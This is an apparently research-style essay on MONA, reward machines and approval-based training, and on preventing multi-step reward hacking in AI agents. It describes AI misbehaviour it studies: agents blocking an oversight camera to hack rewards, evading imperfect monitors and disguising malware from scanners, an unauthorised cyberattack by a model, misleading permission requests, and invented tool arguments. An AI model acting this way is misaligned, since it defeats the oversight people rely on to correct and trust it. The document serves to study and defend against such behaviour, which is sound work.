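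Many training methods for current agents deliberately use such results. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a method that starts from a successful outcome, estimates how necessary each action was, and gives more credit to actions that appear necessary. This makes good use of scarce rewards, but if the success was a hack, the actions that prepared it also get more credit. Using these scores as MONA's approval would bring back the incentive that MONA is supposed to remove.

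### A learned approver

Real approvers make mistakes and have incomplete information, and developers will often want to train a model to stand in for them. Heath (2026) made a first attempt to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, starting with the data the original team had released and replacing the exact approval with a learned one.

The learned approver consists of two simple classifiers that take the time, the state and the action as inputs. One predicts the probability that the agent is on its way to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability of a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, Heath trained the classifiers on 512 examples, adjusted their probabilities to improve calibration, and trained the agent with a horizon of one step.

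| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from the released data, so they confirm what the original experiment recorded but don't independently replicate it. The last column is new. With the learned approver, no hacking appeared in any run, but the agent also rarely completed the task.

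Short training is a likely reason for both. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. An episode can last 50 steps, so 1,536 steps is only about 30 full-length episodes. The hack is harder than the intended task, since the agent has to block the camera and then push in both boxes. An agent that seldom pushes in one box has had little chance to discover the hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. Most settings were also run only once.

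In a longer run, the agent might learn the intended task, or it might find situations in which the classifiers wrongly approve of blocking the camera. More training would not resolve another problem, which is that one of the classifiers learns from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has identified. A fairer test would be to train the approver only on good work and then check whether it gives the agent any credit for blocking the camera.

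### Single steps, lost performance and when to use the method

Heath's experiment used only a grid world, and the evidence for MONA on language models still comes mainly from the original two tasks. Newer work tests the parts of the method separately, because people often train chatbots on scores for single replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model writes one reply to an existing conversation and a reward model scores it, which is one-step optimisation with a learned approver. The trained model exploited the scores, for example by asking several questions at once or offering lists of options.

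The same researchers then trained over whole conversations, using the average score of the replies as the reward, and the model learned some of the same habits. This kind of hacking therefore did not require a long horizon. The scores rewarded the wrong thing within a single reply, a kind of failure that MONA does not address.

A detailed score does not help if it checks the wrong property. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. After 150 training steps with an exact score for the explanations, the model's average true score rose from 0.731 to 0.871. With a weaker check, the measured score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In one example, the decision depended on three features and the model cited eight, which made it trivially true that the cited features were sufficient. An approver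 who rewards a draft for containing all the relevant facts could similarly end up with very long drafts.

The size of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough that the approver can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. For the reporting agent, one tool call is a natural step. If a single step covered reading, writing and sending, a hack that would otherwise take several steps would fit inside it, and the short horizon could not separate its parts.

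MONA's other drawback is that it will almost always collect less total reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise that total. This can mean better work when the reward is a bad measure, as in the coding task, but it means worse work when the reward is accurate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An approver scoring that move in advance would probably have marked it down, even though the rules of Go define winning exactly and there was nothing to hack. One-step scores can also miss ordinary long-term value. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* cites earlier findings that training on the next reply can improve that reply but make the conversation as a whole worse.

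In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before turning to MONA for the systems of the time, since people could still detect most hacks and correct the reward. They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Training against such a monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Their example is an agent that has to make money and starts sending malicious software. If the agent is penalised when a scanner detects the software, ordinary training may favour versions that the scanner doesn't recognise. Under MONA, disguising the code brings no extra reward unless the approver thinks the disguise is useful.

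The case for waiting has become weaker since then. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) points to an incident at the AI company Hugging Face where a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, and traces such behaviour to how developers train agents. An agent receives a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If a violation adds 1 to the reward and detection subtracts 4, breaking the rule raises the expected reward whenever the monitor catches less than a quarter of violations. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor.

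Baum's analysis supports the worry behind MONA, but the same calculation applies to a violation that takes only one step. If the approver is likely to miss the leak, a reporting agent gains by leaking the file in a single send under either method. A short horizon helps only against preparations that make a later leak harder to notice.

### Objections to short-sighted training

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that short-sighted training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback, he argued, is that supervisors must predict consequences, which is much harder than recognising them. A reward for winning at Go is easy to program, but scoring each move in advance takes a better player than the agent. Similarly, a supervisor can judge a speech more easily after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

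Defenders reply that somebody has to forecast effects that take years to appear, and that a trusted approver is a safer choice than the agent in training. AI systems could also help the approver, for instance by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones or arguing opposite sides of it. The strength of the objection then depends on how good this help can get. If the agent comes to understand the task better than the assisted approver, the loss of performance is unavoidable.

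Ngo also considered a compromise in which the approver waits until the episode ends, then scores each step separately. This would make the forecasts unnecessary, but he accepted that it would leave more room for manipulation. If early actions mislead the approver about the result, those actions all get high scores. The later experiment with the frozen model supports that concern, since even a simulated result brought the hack back.

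A second objection is that short-sighted training can still produce an agent that thinks long-term. If the approver rewards actions for their long-term usefulness, an agent does well by working out the long-term consequences itself, and it might come to care about them. Defenders of the method largely concede this. Carlsmith, in a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, likewise argues that training on short episodes can encourage long-term goals if it is meant to produce long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning no longer rewards multi-step hacks. A model could still pursue them because of goals it picked up elsewhere.

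Ngo argues that an agent can manipulate an approver even when each step is judged separately. If an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, the approver has to imagine the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph. If the planned book contains persuasive propaganda, a sufficiently detailed forecast will contain it too and may persuade the approver. A vaguer forecast would avoid the problem, but Ngo doubts that it could guide difficult work. For example, an approver can't reward an agent for making a particular bolt without foreseeing why a rocket will need it.

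The loan experiment partly answers Ngo's dilemma. Rating the summary alone gave the agent enough guidance to reach the best score possible without using nationality, and it did not bring back the hack. But the agent had only one more decision to make after the summary, so the experiment provides little evidence about long projects like novels or rockets, and the dilemma remains open for them.

He also doubted that training would often reward an agent for tampering with its own supervision, because an agent would be unlikely to stumble on a way to do it. In Camera Dropbox, an agent did learn to disable the camera through ordinary training, without anyone suggesting it. But the grid is tiny and the camera is easy to block, so the result shows that such learning is possible, not how likely it is in a well-protected system.

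The most mathematical objection is that approval and reward are interchangeable. For any approval function M(s, a), there is a reward for which M gives the long-run value of every action:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the next action a′, and the second term is zero if the episode has ended. Suppose the approver scores each of the reporting agent's actions with its value in the table of action values, where γ is 0.9. Asking for approval after reading the file scores 0.9, and the best next action, sending, scores 1. The formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is the original reward for asking. For the permitted send it gives 1. One-step training on the table and full-horizon training on the original reward therefore favour the same behaviour.

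Defenders accept the equation but doubt that it matters in practice. They mainly claim that people's mistakes do less harm when they score actions than when they design rewards. A small mistake in a reward can make a useless activity worth repeating indefinitely, whereas a person scoring individual actions would stop approving of it.

The arithmetic alone does not support them. Suppose a designer mistakenly adds a bonus to the reward for every reading of the file. Once the bonus exceeds 0.09, an agent that has read the file does best by reading it again forever. The same happens if the approver adds the bonus to every score for reading. Once the agent has read the file, reading again normally scores 0.81 and asking scores 0.9, so a bonus above 0.09 makes the agent reread forever. Approval does better only if the approver responds to the repetition by scoring the fifth reading lower than the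 first, which requires a record of the previous four.

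## Putting a memory into the approval signal

The approver in the last example needed a count of earlier readings, and a reward machine can supply one. The approver then gives each action a score A(s, u, a), where s is the environment state, u is the memory state and a is the action. The score is the approver's forecast of how useful the action will be, given what the machine has recorded so far. Training keeps MONA's one-step horizon, so for each pair (s, u) it reinforces the action with the highest score.

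A well-informed approver would score the reporting agent's actions with the action values worked out earlier. Sending scores −1 in u₁, where the agent has no permission, and 1 in u₂, where it has permission. Asking scores 0.9 in both states.

An approver who can't see u has to give every send the same score, because the finished report and the open mail program look alike in both memory states. If a share p of the sends are permitted, the accurate score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is higher than the score for asking, 0.9, only when p is above 0.95. The agent learns to keep asking and never send if p is below 0.95, and to send at once, with or without permission, if p is above it. Once the agent sends at once, forbidden sends become common, p falls, and an accurate approver has to lower the score again.

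When the reward machine's state u is visible, one-step training can in principle do as well as training over the full horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon if the approver exactly forecasts the best achievable future reward. If the approver instead correctly forecasts how well they would do themselves from that point, the agent ends up at least as good as the approver. Both proofs apply to any Markov decision process. A reward machine and its environment together form one, so the results carry over as long as the forecasts take u into account.

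### One training step

With a memory, the order of events within a step matters:

1. The agent sees s and u and proposes an action a.
2. The approver reads s, u and a, and gives the score A(s, u, a).
3. The training program stores this score as the whole reward for a.
4. The environment carries out the action, and the labelling function returns the events of the step.
5. The machine moves from u to u′, and the next step starts from the new pair.

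An episode in which the agent reads the file again after getting permission goes like this:

| Step | Memory before | Action | Score | Event | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₀ | Read | 0.81 | *read* | u₁ |
| 2 | u₁ | Ask | 0.9 | *approve* | u₂ |
| 3 | u₂ | Read | 0.81 | *read* | u₁ |
| 4 | u₁ | Send | −1 | *send* | breach |

Training compares each action's score with the scores other actions would get in the same memory state. At step 3, sending would have scored 1, so the agent learns not to reread the file at that point. At step 4, asking would have scored 0.9. The −1 penalty applies only to the send, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would also apply part of it to the second reading.

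"Approval" can mean a permission or a score, and the two are needed at different times. A permission has to arrive while the agent is working, because it changes the memory state for the next action. The approver can give the score after the episode ends, as long as they see only what the record contained when the agent acted. Different people or models can therefore give the permission and the score.

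### Does the agent gain by steering the memory?

Getting permission at one step raises the score for sending at the next, so an agent that plans ahead would gain by steering the memory state. Under MONA's theorem, a one-step agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the theorem's diagram contains no memory. The extension below is an inference from the theorem, not a published result.

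Let uᵢ₋₁ be the memory state when the agent chooses action aᵢ, and let uᵢ be the state that the machine moves to afterwards. The score for aᵢ uses uᵢ₋₁, which the agent can no longer change. The new memory state affects only later scores:

aᵢ → uᵢ → rᵢ₊₁ᴬ

aᵢ → uᵢ → uᵢ₊₁ → … → rⱼᴬ

None of these rewards counts for aᵢ, so aᵢ cannot influence, through uᵢ, any reward that does. Adding a memory therefore does not by itself restore the incentive. The agent still learns to ask for permission, but only because the approver expects asking to help, and it earns the same score for asking whether or not it receives permission.

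This argument depends on the approver scoring the action before the machine updates. If the score comes afterwards and uses the new memory state, the diagram gains a path to a reward that counts:

aᵢ → uᵢ → rᵢᴬ

Suppose the approver grants half of all honest requests and nine in ten misleading ones, and the value of u₁ is about 0.82 given the honest rate. If the approver scores requests in advance, both kinds get 0.82 unless something about the misleading one looks wrong. If the approver scores after the update, a request that succeeded gets 0.9 and one that failed gets 0.74. Honest requests then average 0.82 and misleading ones 0.88, so training favours misleading requests.

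Treating the memory as part of the environment state would hide this problem. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control sᵢ, the state just after the action, and this includes the updated memory if the memory is part of sᵢ. The designer has to leave the memory out of sᵢ and give the approver the older value separately.

Existing reward machines were not designed around this order, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require it. Parac and Ardon define the reward as a function of the old and new memory states. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the reward depends on the old memory state and the current events, which can include a permission granted during the same step. A designer can use either machine's transition rules to keep the record, but should leave scoring to the approver.

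A human approver who has just granted a request already knows the new memory state, even if the screen still shows the old one. The approver should therefore score the request before answering it, or let someone else score it.

### What the memory may record

MONA requires that an action's score not depend on what happens after the action. How easily a memory can break this requirement depends on what the memory records.

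| The memory records | Example | What a score based on the updated memory would add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | The agent called the file reader | Nothing, since the approver already sees the action |
| The approver's decisions | The approver agreed to this draft | Whether the approver has just said yes |
| Observed outcomes | The tests passed, the client replied | The result of the action itself |

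A record of the agent's actions is the safest choice, because the detector only has to read the log of tool calls and a mistake in the update order does little harm. But a tool call may fail, and in the retail example from the first section, the rule requires a successful identity lookup, so a log of attempted lookups is not enough.

The approver's past decisions are also safe in principle, because they come from the approver and not from the environment. But they can still let outcomes affect the approval signal indirectly. For example, if the approver waits for the client's reply to one message before permitting the next, the permission depends on that reply.

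Recording outcomes in the memory is less risky when the approver uses them only to score later actions. Suppose the memory records that the agent's tests passed, and the approver uses this when scoring a later action. The score for writing the tests doesn't change, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. MONA already lets earlier actions affect later scores, since the state that the approver sees at each step results from those actions. The danger is in scoring an action by its own result, as happened with the trial runs in the loan experiment.

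Recording outcomes in the memory leaves less room for error, because the protection depends entirely on the update order and the one-step horizon. A cautious designer would record actions and permissions by default, and add outcomes only where they are part of the rule.

### Machine, transcript or final score

The approver could also account for history without a reward machine, by reading the full transcript before scoring each action or by giving a single score to the whole episode at the end.

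| Where the history is | Cost | Auditability | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rules and a detector to build, then very little per step | Anyone can read the rules and replay a history | One step |
| Transcript | Nothing to build, but more to read at every step | The reasons for a score may be hard to check | One step, if the transcript stops at the action |
| One score per episode | One judgement per episode | A checklist is clear but does not show which step was at fault | Whole episode |

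The transcript is the easiest option to set up, and it keeps details that a detector would lose, such as "fine, but hold it until Monday". But in a 200-step episode, an approver who rereads everything before each score reads 19,900 earlier steps in total, while a reward machine makes 200 updates. The approver also has to work out each time whether a permission is still in force.

A model can find the relevant fact in a transcript and still fail to use it. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a required value, such as a phone number. The model noted in its reasoning that the value was missing in 95% of its responses, but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case it decided to ask and then called the tool with an invented number. These were tests of an agent, but a model acting as approver could make the same kind of mistake, such as noting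 that a permission has lapsed and still giving the send a high score.

The agent needs the memory state too, and reward alone often fails to teach it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small recurrent networks to steer an automaton into an accepting state. The networks saw every event but not the automaton's state. Allchin then tried to read the state from each network's internal activity with a simple classifier. For one type of automaton, this failed in 86 of 103 cases, although the networks were capable of representing the state.

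These were permutation automata, in which no event leads from two different states to the same next state. An example is a machine that tracks whether the agent has sent an even or odd number of messages. The reporting agent's machine is not a permutation automaton, because a reading leads to u₁ from every state, but Allchin also found failures among other automata. On two simple counting tasks, an extra reward for progress at every step taught the networks about as much of the state as training them to predict it directly did. Foresight approval also gives a score at every step, so it may help in the same way, though showing u to the agent is simpler.

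A single score for the episode requires the fewest judgements, and the approver can check rules about order by reading the complete log. But the score has to count towards every action that led to it, so training no longer has a one-step horizon.

For the reporting agent, a reward machine and a partial transcript would work well together. The machine tracks whether a permission is in force, and the approver reads that status along with the current draft and recipient. The approver can then concentrate on the content, which the machine can't judge.

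### Restraining bolts

Keeping the rule and its memory outside the agent is an established idea. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a "restraining bolt", named after the Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do. The bolt attaches to an existing reinforcement learning agent, which keeps its own sensors and reward.

The bolt has its own sensors and a set of rules written in temporal logic over finite histories. Each rule is translated into an automaton. After every step, the bolt sends the agent the current state of each automaton and an extra reward for each rule that the history satisfies. The agent never sees the bolt's sensor readings.

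One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can detect where the items and people are, and its own reward trains it to deliver any item to any person. The bolt adds the rule that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. Only the bolt has information on each person's identity, age and past deliveries. In a simulation with two guests and four deliveries, the robot learned to follow the rule in about a minute.

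The same bolt can also control different agents. In the video game Breakout, De Giacomo and colleagues required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, and another could also shoot. Both learned to follow the rule with the same bolt, but they used different strategies. The shooting agent trained for five minutes, and the other trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall.

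De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton states. In effect, the proof assumes that nothing else the bolt observes helps to predict what happens next. That assumption can fail, for instance, if only the bolt observes a refusal by the approver who never agrees after refusing once.

The bolt also does not guarantee that the agent will obey the rule during or after training. Nobody checks in advance whether the agent can satisfy the rule, and the extra reward competes with the agent's own, so the designer has to make the extra reward large enough to affect the agent's behavior.

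The bolt is useful as a model for approval mainly because it has separate sensors and shares its memory state with the agent. Its rewards work differently from MONA's. They depend on the automaton state after the update, and the experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away still had 37% of its value. This gives the agent a strong incentive to steer the bolt's memory.

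### Safety training of language-model agents

Most recent methods for training language-model agents rely on the transcript, which the agents already have in their context. Some of these methods reward agents for following rules about the order of their actions, including rules about asking for permission.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts user requests into benign, malicious and sensitive ones. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user for confirmation before acting on sensitive ones, such as a request to delete a directory. During training, a program answers "yes" or "no" at random. The agent earns the reward only if it asked and then acted after a "yes" or held back after a "no".

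This rule needs a small memory of whether the agent has asked and what the answer was. Because the answer is random, no wording makes a "yes" more likely, so the agent can't learn to manipulate the approver. The reward cannot cancel a permission, so it doesn't cover a case like the second reading in the running example. It also spans more than one step, since it covers both the request and the action that follows.

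Sha and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table compares the original models with those trained on the three kinds of user request. Higher scores are better.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Tool use, public benchmark (BFCL) | 95.3 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| Tool use, live version of BFCL | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 32.2 |
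| Tool use, the researchers' own test | 56.0 | 97.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |

The agents learned to ask almost every time. Sha and colleagues conclude that the training preserves utility, but it did so only on their own test. On the public benchmark, the larger model lost more than a quarter of its score. The caution also didn't transfer reliably to attacks hidden in tool outputs. On one benchmark of such attacks, where lower is better, the larger model's score rose from 12.4 to 51.4. Training on malicious tool outputs as well lowered that score to 3.0, but the score on sensitive requests fell to 86.2.

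*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole trajectory with a rubric, a checklist that GPT-5.1 writes for each task. The rubric covers the choice of tools, their arguments, the final response and helpfulness. It can require one tool call to come before another, specify which call comes first or last, or limit the number of calls. A program checks every item except refusals, which a separate model recognises. The items add up to a weighted score between −1 and 1.

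The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, a method known as GRPO. Loye and colleagues used 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. They measured risk as the average over four safety benchmarks and measured utility with BFCL.

| Model | Risk before | Risk after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
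| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 15.9 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 24.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

Utility held up much better here than in the earlier work. Loye and colleagues also compared their rubric with a simpler reward based on the one by Sha and colleagues, which reached a risk of 24.2 on Qwen3-8B. But Loye and colleagues removed the confirmation check from the simpler reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether rubrics work better than rewarding the agent for asking for confirmation.

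It is also unclear how much the ordering rules contributed. Removing the tool-use part of the rubric lowered the safety score by 5.7 points, but that part contains lists of required and forbidden tools as well as the ordering rules. A rule that one call must precede another can't express that a later event cancels a permission, so the rubric would need something like the "since" operator to cover such cases.

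Temporal logic can supply such rules, and at least one group has trained a language-model agent with it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write a procedure as a list of weighted formulas and give the completed trace a compliance score:

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / total weight)

Qwen3-4B was trained on 300 short tasks with arithmetic tools. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correct answer, and a quarter for similarity to a reference solution. On procedures not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5.

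A weighted score lets the agent make up for breaking a rule by doing better on another goal. If the rule against unapproved sends had a tenth of the total weight, breaking it would lower the score by 0.05, while a correct answer would raise it by 0.25. For a rule that must always hold, the designer would have to make the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking it.

Elkoussy and Perez can also check each tool call against the history before it runs. They use this check to block calls with a warning, which improved compliance in five of seven models. They do not use it to train the agent. Other systems also enforce ordering rules only while the agent works. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a separate verifier that tracks a workflow's progress and tells the agent which steps are missing. Kamath and colleagues check temporal rules while the model generates its tool calls and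 make it retry after a violation, which gave perfect compliance on a standard benchmark.

Some training methods come closer to MONA's short horizon. Lu and colleagues built training situations by changing one condition in a recorded interaction, for example by removing a value that the user had supplied. The correct next action then changes from calling the tool to asking. They compared one-step training, which rewards only the next action, with training over short interactions, in which an agent that acts before it has the required information earns nothing. The results for Qwen3-8B are percentages:

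| Training | Accuracy over several turns | Invented tool use when no tool was available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| One step, original data | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| One step, constructed situations | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| Short interactions, constructed situations | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| Short interactions plus a comparison of paired situations | 55.2 | 56.1 |

One-step training gained most from situations where the history determined the right action. Extending it to short interactions added only about one point of accuracy, and the agent invented tool use more often. The full method was even more accurate, but it also adds a term that scores the agent's words against both versions of a situation, so the gain does not come from the longer horizon alone.

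*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes another one-step reward, which is 1 if the agent's next tool call, given the calls so far, exactly matches a known correct call. It combines this with a reward for the final outcome. In both projects, the one-step reward depends on a known correct action, so neither shows how well an approver could judge an action without one to compare it with.

No known published experiment combines a reward machine or temporal formulas with one-step optimisation and foresight approval. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used language models to write reward machines, but the agents trained with those machines were not language models. The case for memory-dependent approval therefore rests on the incentive argument and on separate evidence for its parts.

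## What a short horizon does to rules about sequences

A reward machine can give the reporting agent the right reward at every step, and a one-step learner can still learn very little from it, because most steps that comply with the rule earn nothing when the agent takes them. The example is small enough to calculate how much is missing. The numbers below for the reporting agent are original calculations from its reward machine, not results from an experiment or a published paper. They assume γ = 0.9 and an approver who always agrees, unless stated otherwise.

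### Learning from payouts alone

Suppose training uses only the machine's own rewards and a horizon of one step. Each action then earns its immediate payout and nothing more:

| Memory state | Read | Ask | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: file not read | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁: read, not approved since | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂: read and approved | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent learns not to send in u₁ and to send in u₂, but it doesn't learn to read or ask first.

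With only three actions, an agent that picks at random among equally good ones will sooner or later read, then ask, then send. Its value from the start is 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the best policy. An office agent with hundreds of possible tool calls would rarely find the right sequence by chance, and even a small penalty can stop the agent from asking at all. If the designer subtracts 0.01 for each request because requests take up the approver's time, asking in u₁ scores −0.01 and rereading the file scores 0, so a one-step learner never asks. For a full-horizon learner, asking is still worth 0.89.

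### Paying for the next memory state

Adding a forecast to each payout solves this:

score = payout + 0.9 × V(u′)

Here u′ is the next memory state and V(u′) is its value under the best policy, which is 0 for the two terminal states. The scores are the action values worked out earlier. In u₀, reading scores 0.81, against 0.729 for asking or sending. In u₁, asking scores 0.9, against 0.81 for rereading. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action therefore follows the best policy over the full horizon. If the approver might refuse, the forecast has to average over both answers.

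This is an instance of the first of Farquhar and colleagues' two theorems from the previous section. They call approval ideal if it equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy. The payout plus this approval is, by definition, the long-run value of the action. A policy that picks the action with the highest long-run value in every state satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is optimal.

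"Optimal" here means optimal for the rewards being forecast, which may be flawed. If those rewards favour a hack, an approver who forecasts them perfectly will teach the hack one step at a time. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers avoided this by computing the forecasts from a different reward, which gives +1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for each later one. The theorem therefore shows that a one-step horizon need not reduce performance, but not that the learned behaviour is safe.

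In the second theorem, the approver forecasts their own results and need not be optimal. Suppose the approver knows the rule but wastes a third of their steps, so their own value from u₀ is 0.70. They still forecast a higher value for reading than for asking in u₀ (0.73 against 0.63), and a higher value for asking than for reading in u₁ (0.86 against 0.73), so the agent learns the best policy and earns 0.81. The general proof uses the policy improvement theorem, by which an agent does at least as well as the approver if it always takes the step that would be best if the approver continued from there. Farquhar and colleagues call MONA a one-step improvement on an expert and imitation a "0-step" improvement.

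An agent that does "at least as well" can still do badly if the approver would never send any report. That approver forecasts a value of 0 everywhere, so the scores are again just the payouts. The agent will send a report if it reaches u₂, but it has no reason to ask for permission.

The forecasts don't have to be accurate, though. In this example, any positive estimates that rise from u₀ to u₁ to u₂ produce the right choices, even 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, as long as the estimate for u₂ is below about 1.11. If the approver values u₂ at 1.2, asking again in u₂ scores 1.08 and sending scores 1, so the agent keeps requesting permission it already has.

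Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same point with a different goal, which is to make learning faster. They change the reward and the discount factor together:

new reward = r + (1 − λ) γ h(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

The function h is a guess at the value of each state. At λ = 0 the agent learns from one step plus this guess, and at λ = 1 it faces the original problem. In the paper's example, a row of ten cells, a short-sighted agent goes left for a small early reward, while the best policy goes right and accepts a penalty on the way. Two guesses were tried at λ = 0.5, one from the values of a policy that moves at random and the other from the values of the short-sighted policy. The agent learned the best policy only with the random policy's values. That policy earns less from the starting cell than the short-sighted one,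 but its values follow the same trend along the row as the true values.

Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so the agent relies less and less on the guess and eventually optimises the full return. This protects the agent from a bad guess, but in a task with a multi-step hack it would also bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

### Shaping that misleads a one-step learner

Designers often add forecasts to a reward machine through potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method, which gives every state a potential Φ and adds this term to the reward:

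F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains this form with the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, riding in circles earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, an agent learning to ride a bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potentials, moving away from the goal loses as many points as moving towards it gained, apart from discounting, so riding in circles gains nothing.

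The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the long-run value of an action. The result is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the original long-run value and Q′ is the value with shaping. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same whatever potential the designer chooses.

This guarantee applies to long-run values, which a one-step learner never computes. The learner compares only the payout plus γΦ(u′), since Φ(u) is the same for every action in a memory state. The choice of potential therefore affects which action it prefers. The next table gives the shaped rewards for two potentials, the value V and its negative.

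| Memory state | Action | Φ = V | Φ = −V |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Read | **0** | 0 |
| u₀ | Ask or send | −0.081 | **0.081** |
| u₁ | Read again or wait | −0.09 | **0.09** |
| u₁ | Ask | **0** | 0 |
| u₁ | Send | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| u₂ | Read again | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| u₂ | Ask again | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₂ | Send | **0** | **2** |

In the column for Φ = V, every optimal action gets zero and every other action gets a negative number, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe for this potential in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A one-step learner can therefore act optimally by choosing the action with the highest number.

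With Φ = −V, a one-step learner never reads the file. If it starts in u₁, it waits rather than asks, because the reward is 0.09 per step for waiting and 0 for asking. The penalty still deters it from sending without permission, but if the machine gave a reward of 0 for a breach instead of −1, doing so would score 0.9, more than any other action in u₁.

The negative potential comes from the 2020 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, who use it to shape rewards automatically. A program treats the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose the events, computes the value of each memory state, and uses the negative of that value as the potential. In their example, a robot must deliver coffee without breaking a decoration. With γ = 0.9, waiting earns 0.09 before the robot has the coffee and 0.1 after. Breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.0, because it ends the episode and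 every terminal state must have the same potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out this side effect.

It doesn't harm a full-horizon learner, which would lose a larger reward by ending the episode early. In the reporting example with a penalty-free breach, asking and then sending is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice as much as the breach. Shaping with the negative potential even sped up Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds, but it made every method worse in the water world.

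Camacho and colleagues chose potentials that also suit short-sighted agents. These potentials rise towards the goal and are zero in states from which the agent can't reach it. For the care robot, the potential is 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after lunch and medicine. In their test with university courses, the potential rose with each course passed and fell to zero if the agent broke a prerequisite.

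The same idea works for the reporting agent. With potentials of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for u₀, u₁ and u₂, and 0 for both terminal states, a one-step learner's highest-scoring action is reading in u₀ (0.45) and asking in u₁ (0.675). A breach scores at most 0, even without a penalty. The 1999 guarantee applies equally to this potential and −V, so it doesn't help in choosing between them for one-step training.

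Shaping can also fail in MONA because of how the code divides episodes. Müller and Kudenko explain that the potential must be zero whenever an episode ends, including when the training program cuts it off. MONA's code cuts every episode into one-step episodes, so if the shaping code treats each of these as finished, Φ(u′) is always zero. In u₁, reading and asking then both score −0.9 and sending scores −1.9, the same differences as without shaping. A term that is guaranteed never to change a one-step learner's best action can't guide that learner, so the forecast has to count as part of the reward, as it does in MONA.

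### Prohibitions, obligations and dead ends

How much foresight a rule requires of the approver depends on when a violation becomes visible. A forbidden send is visible at once, because the machine's state already records that no permission is in force. The penalty applies to the send itself, and the approver doesn't have to predict anything. In the running example a breach also ends the episode, so no later benefit can make up for it. If the episode continued, the penalty would have to outweigh any benefit the approver predicted from the agent's later actions.

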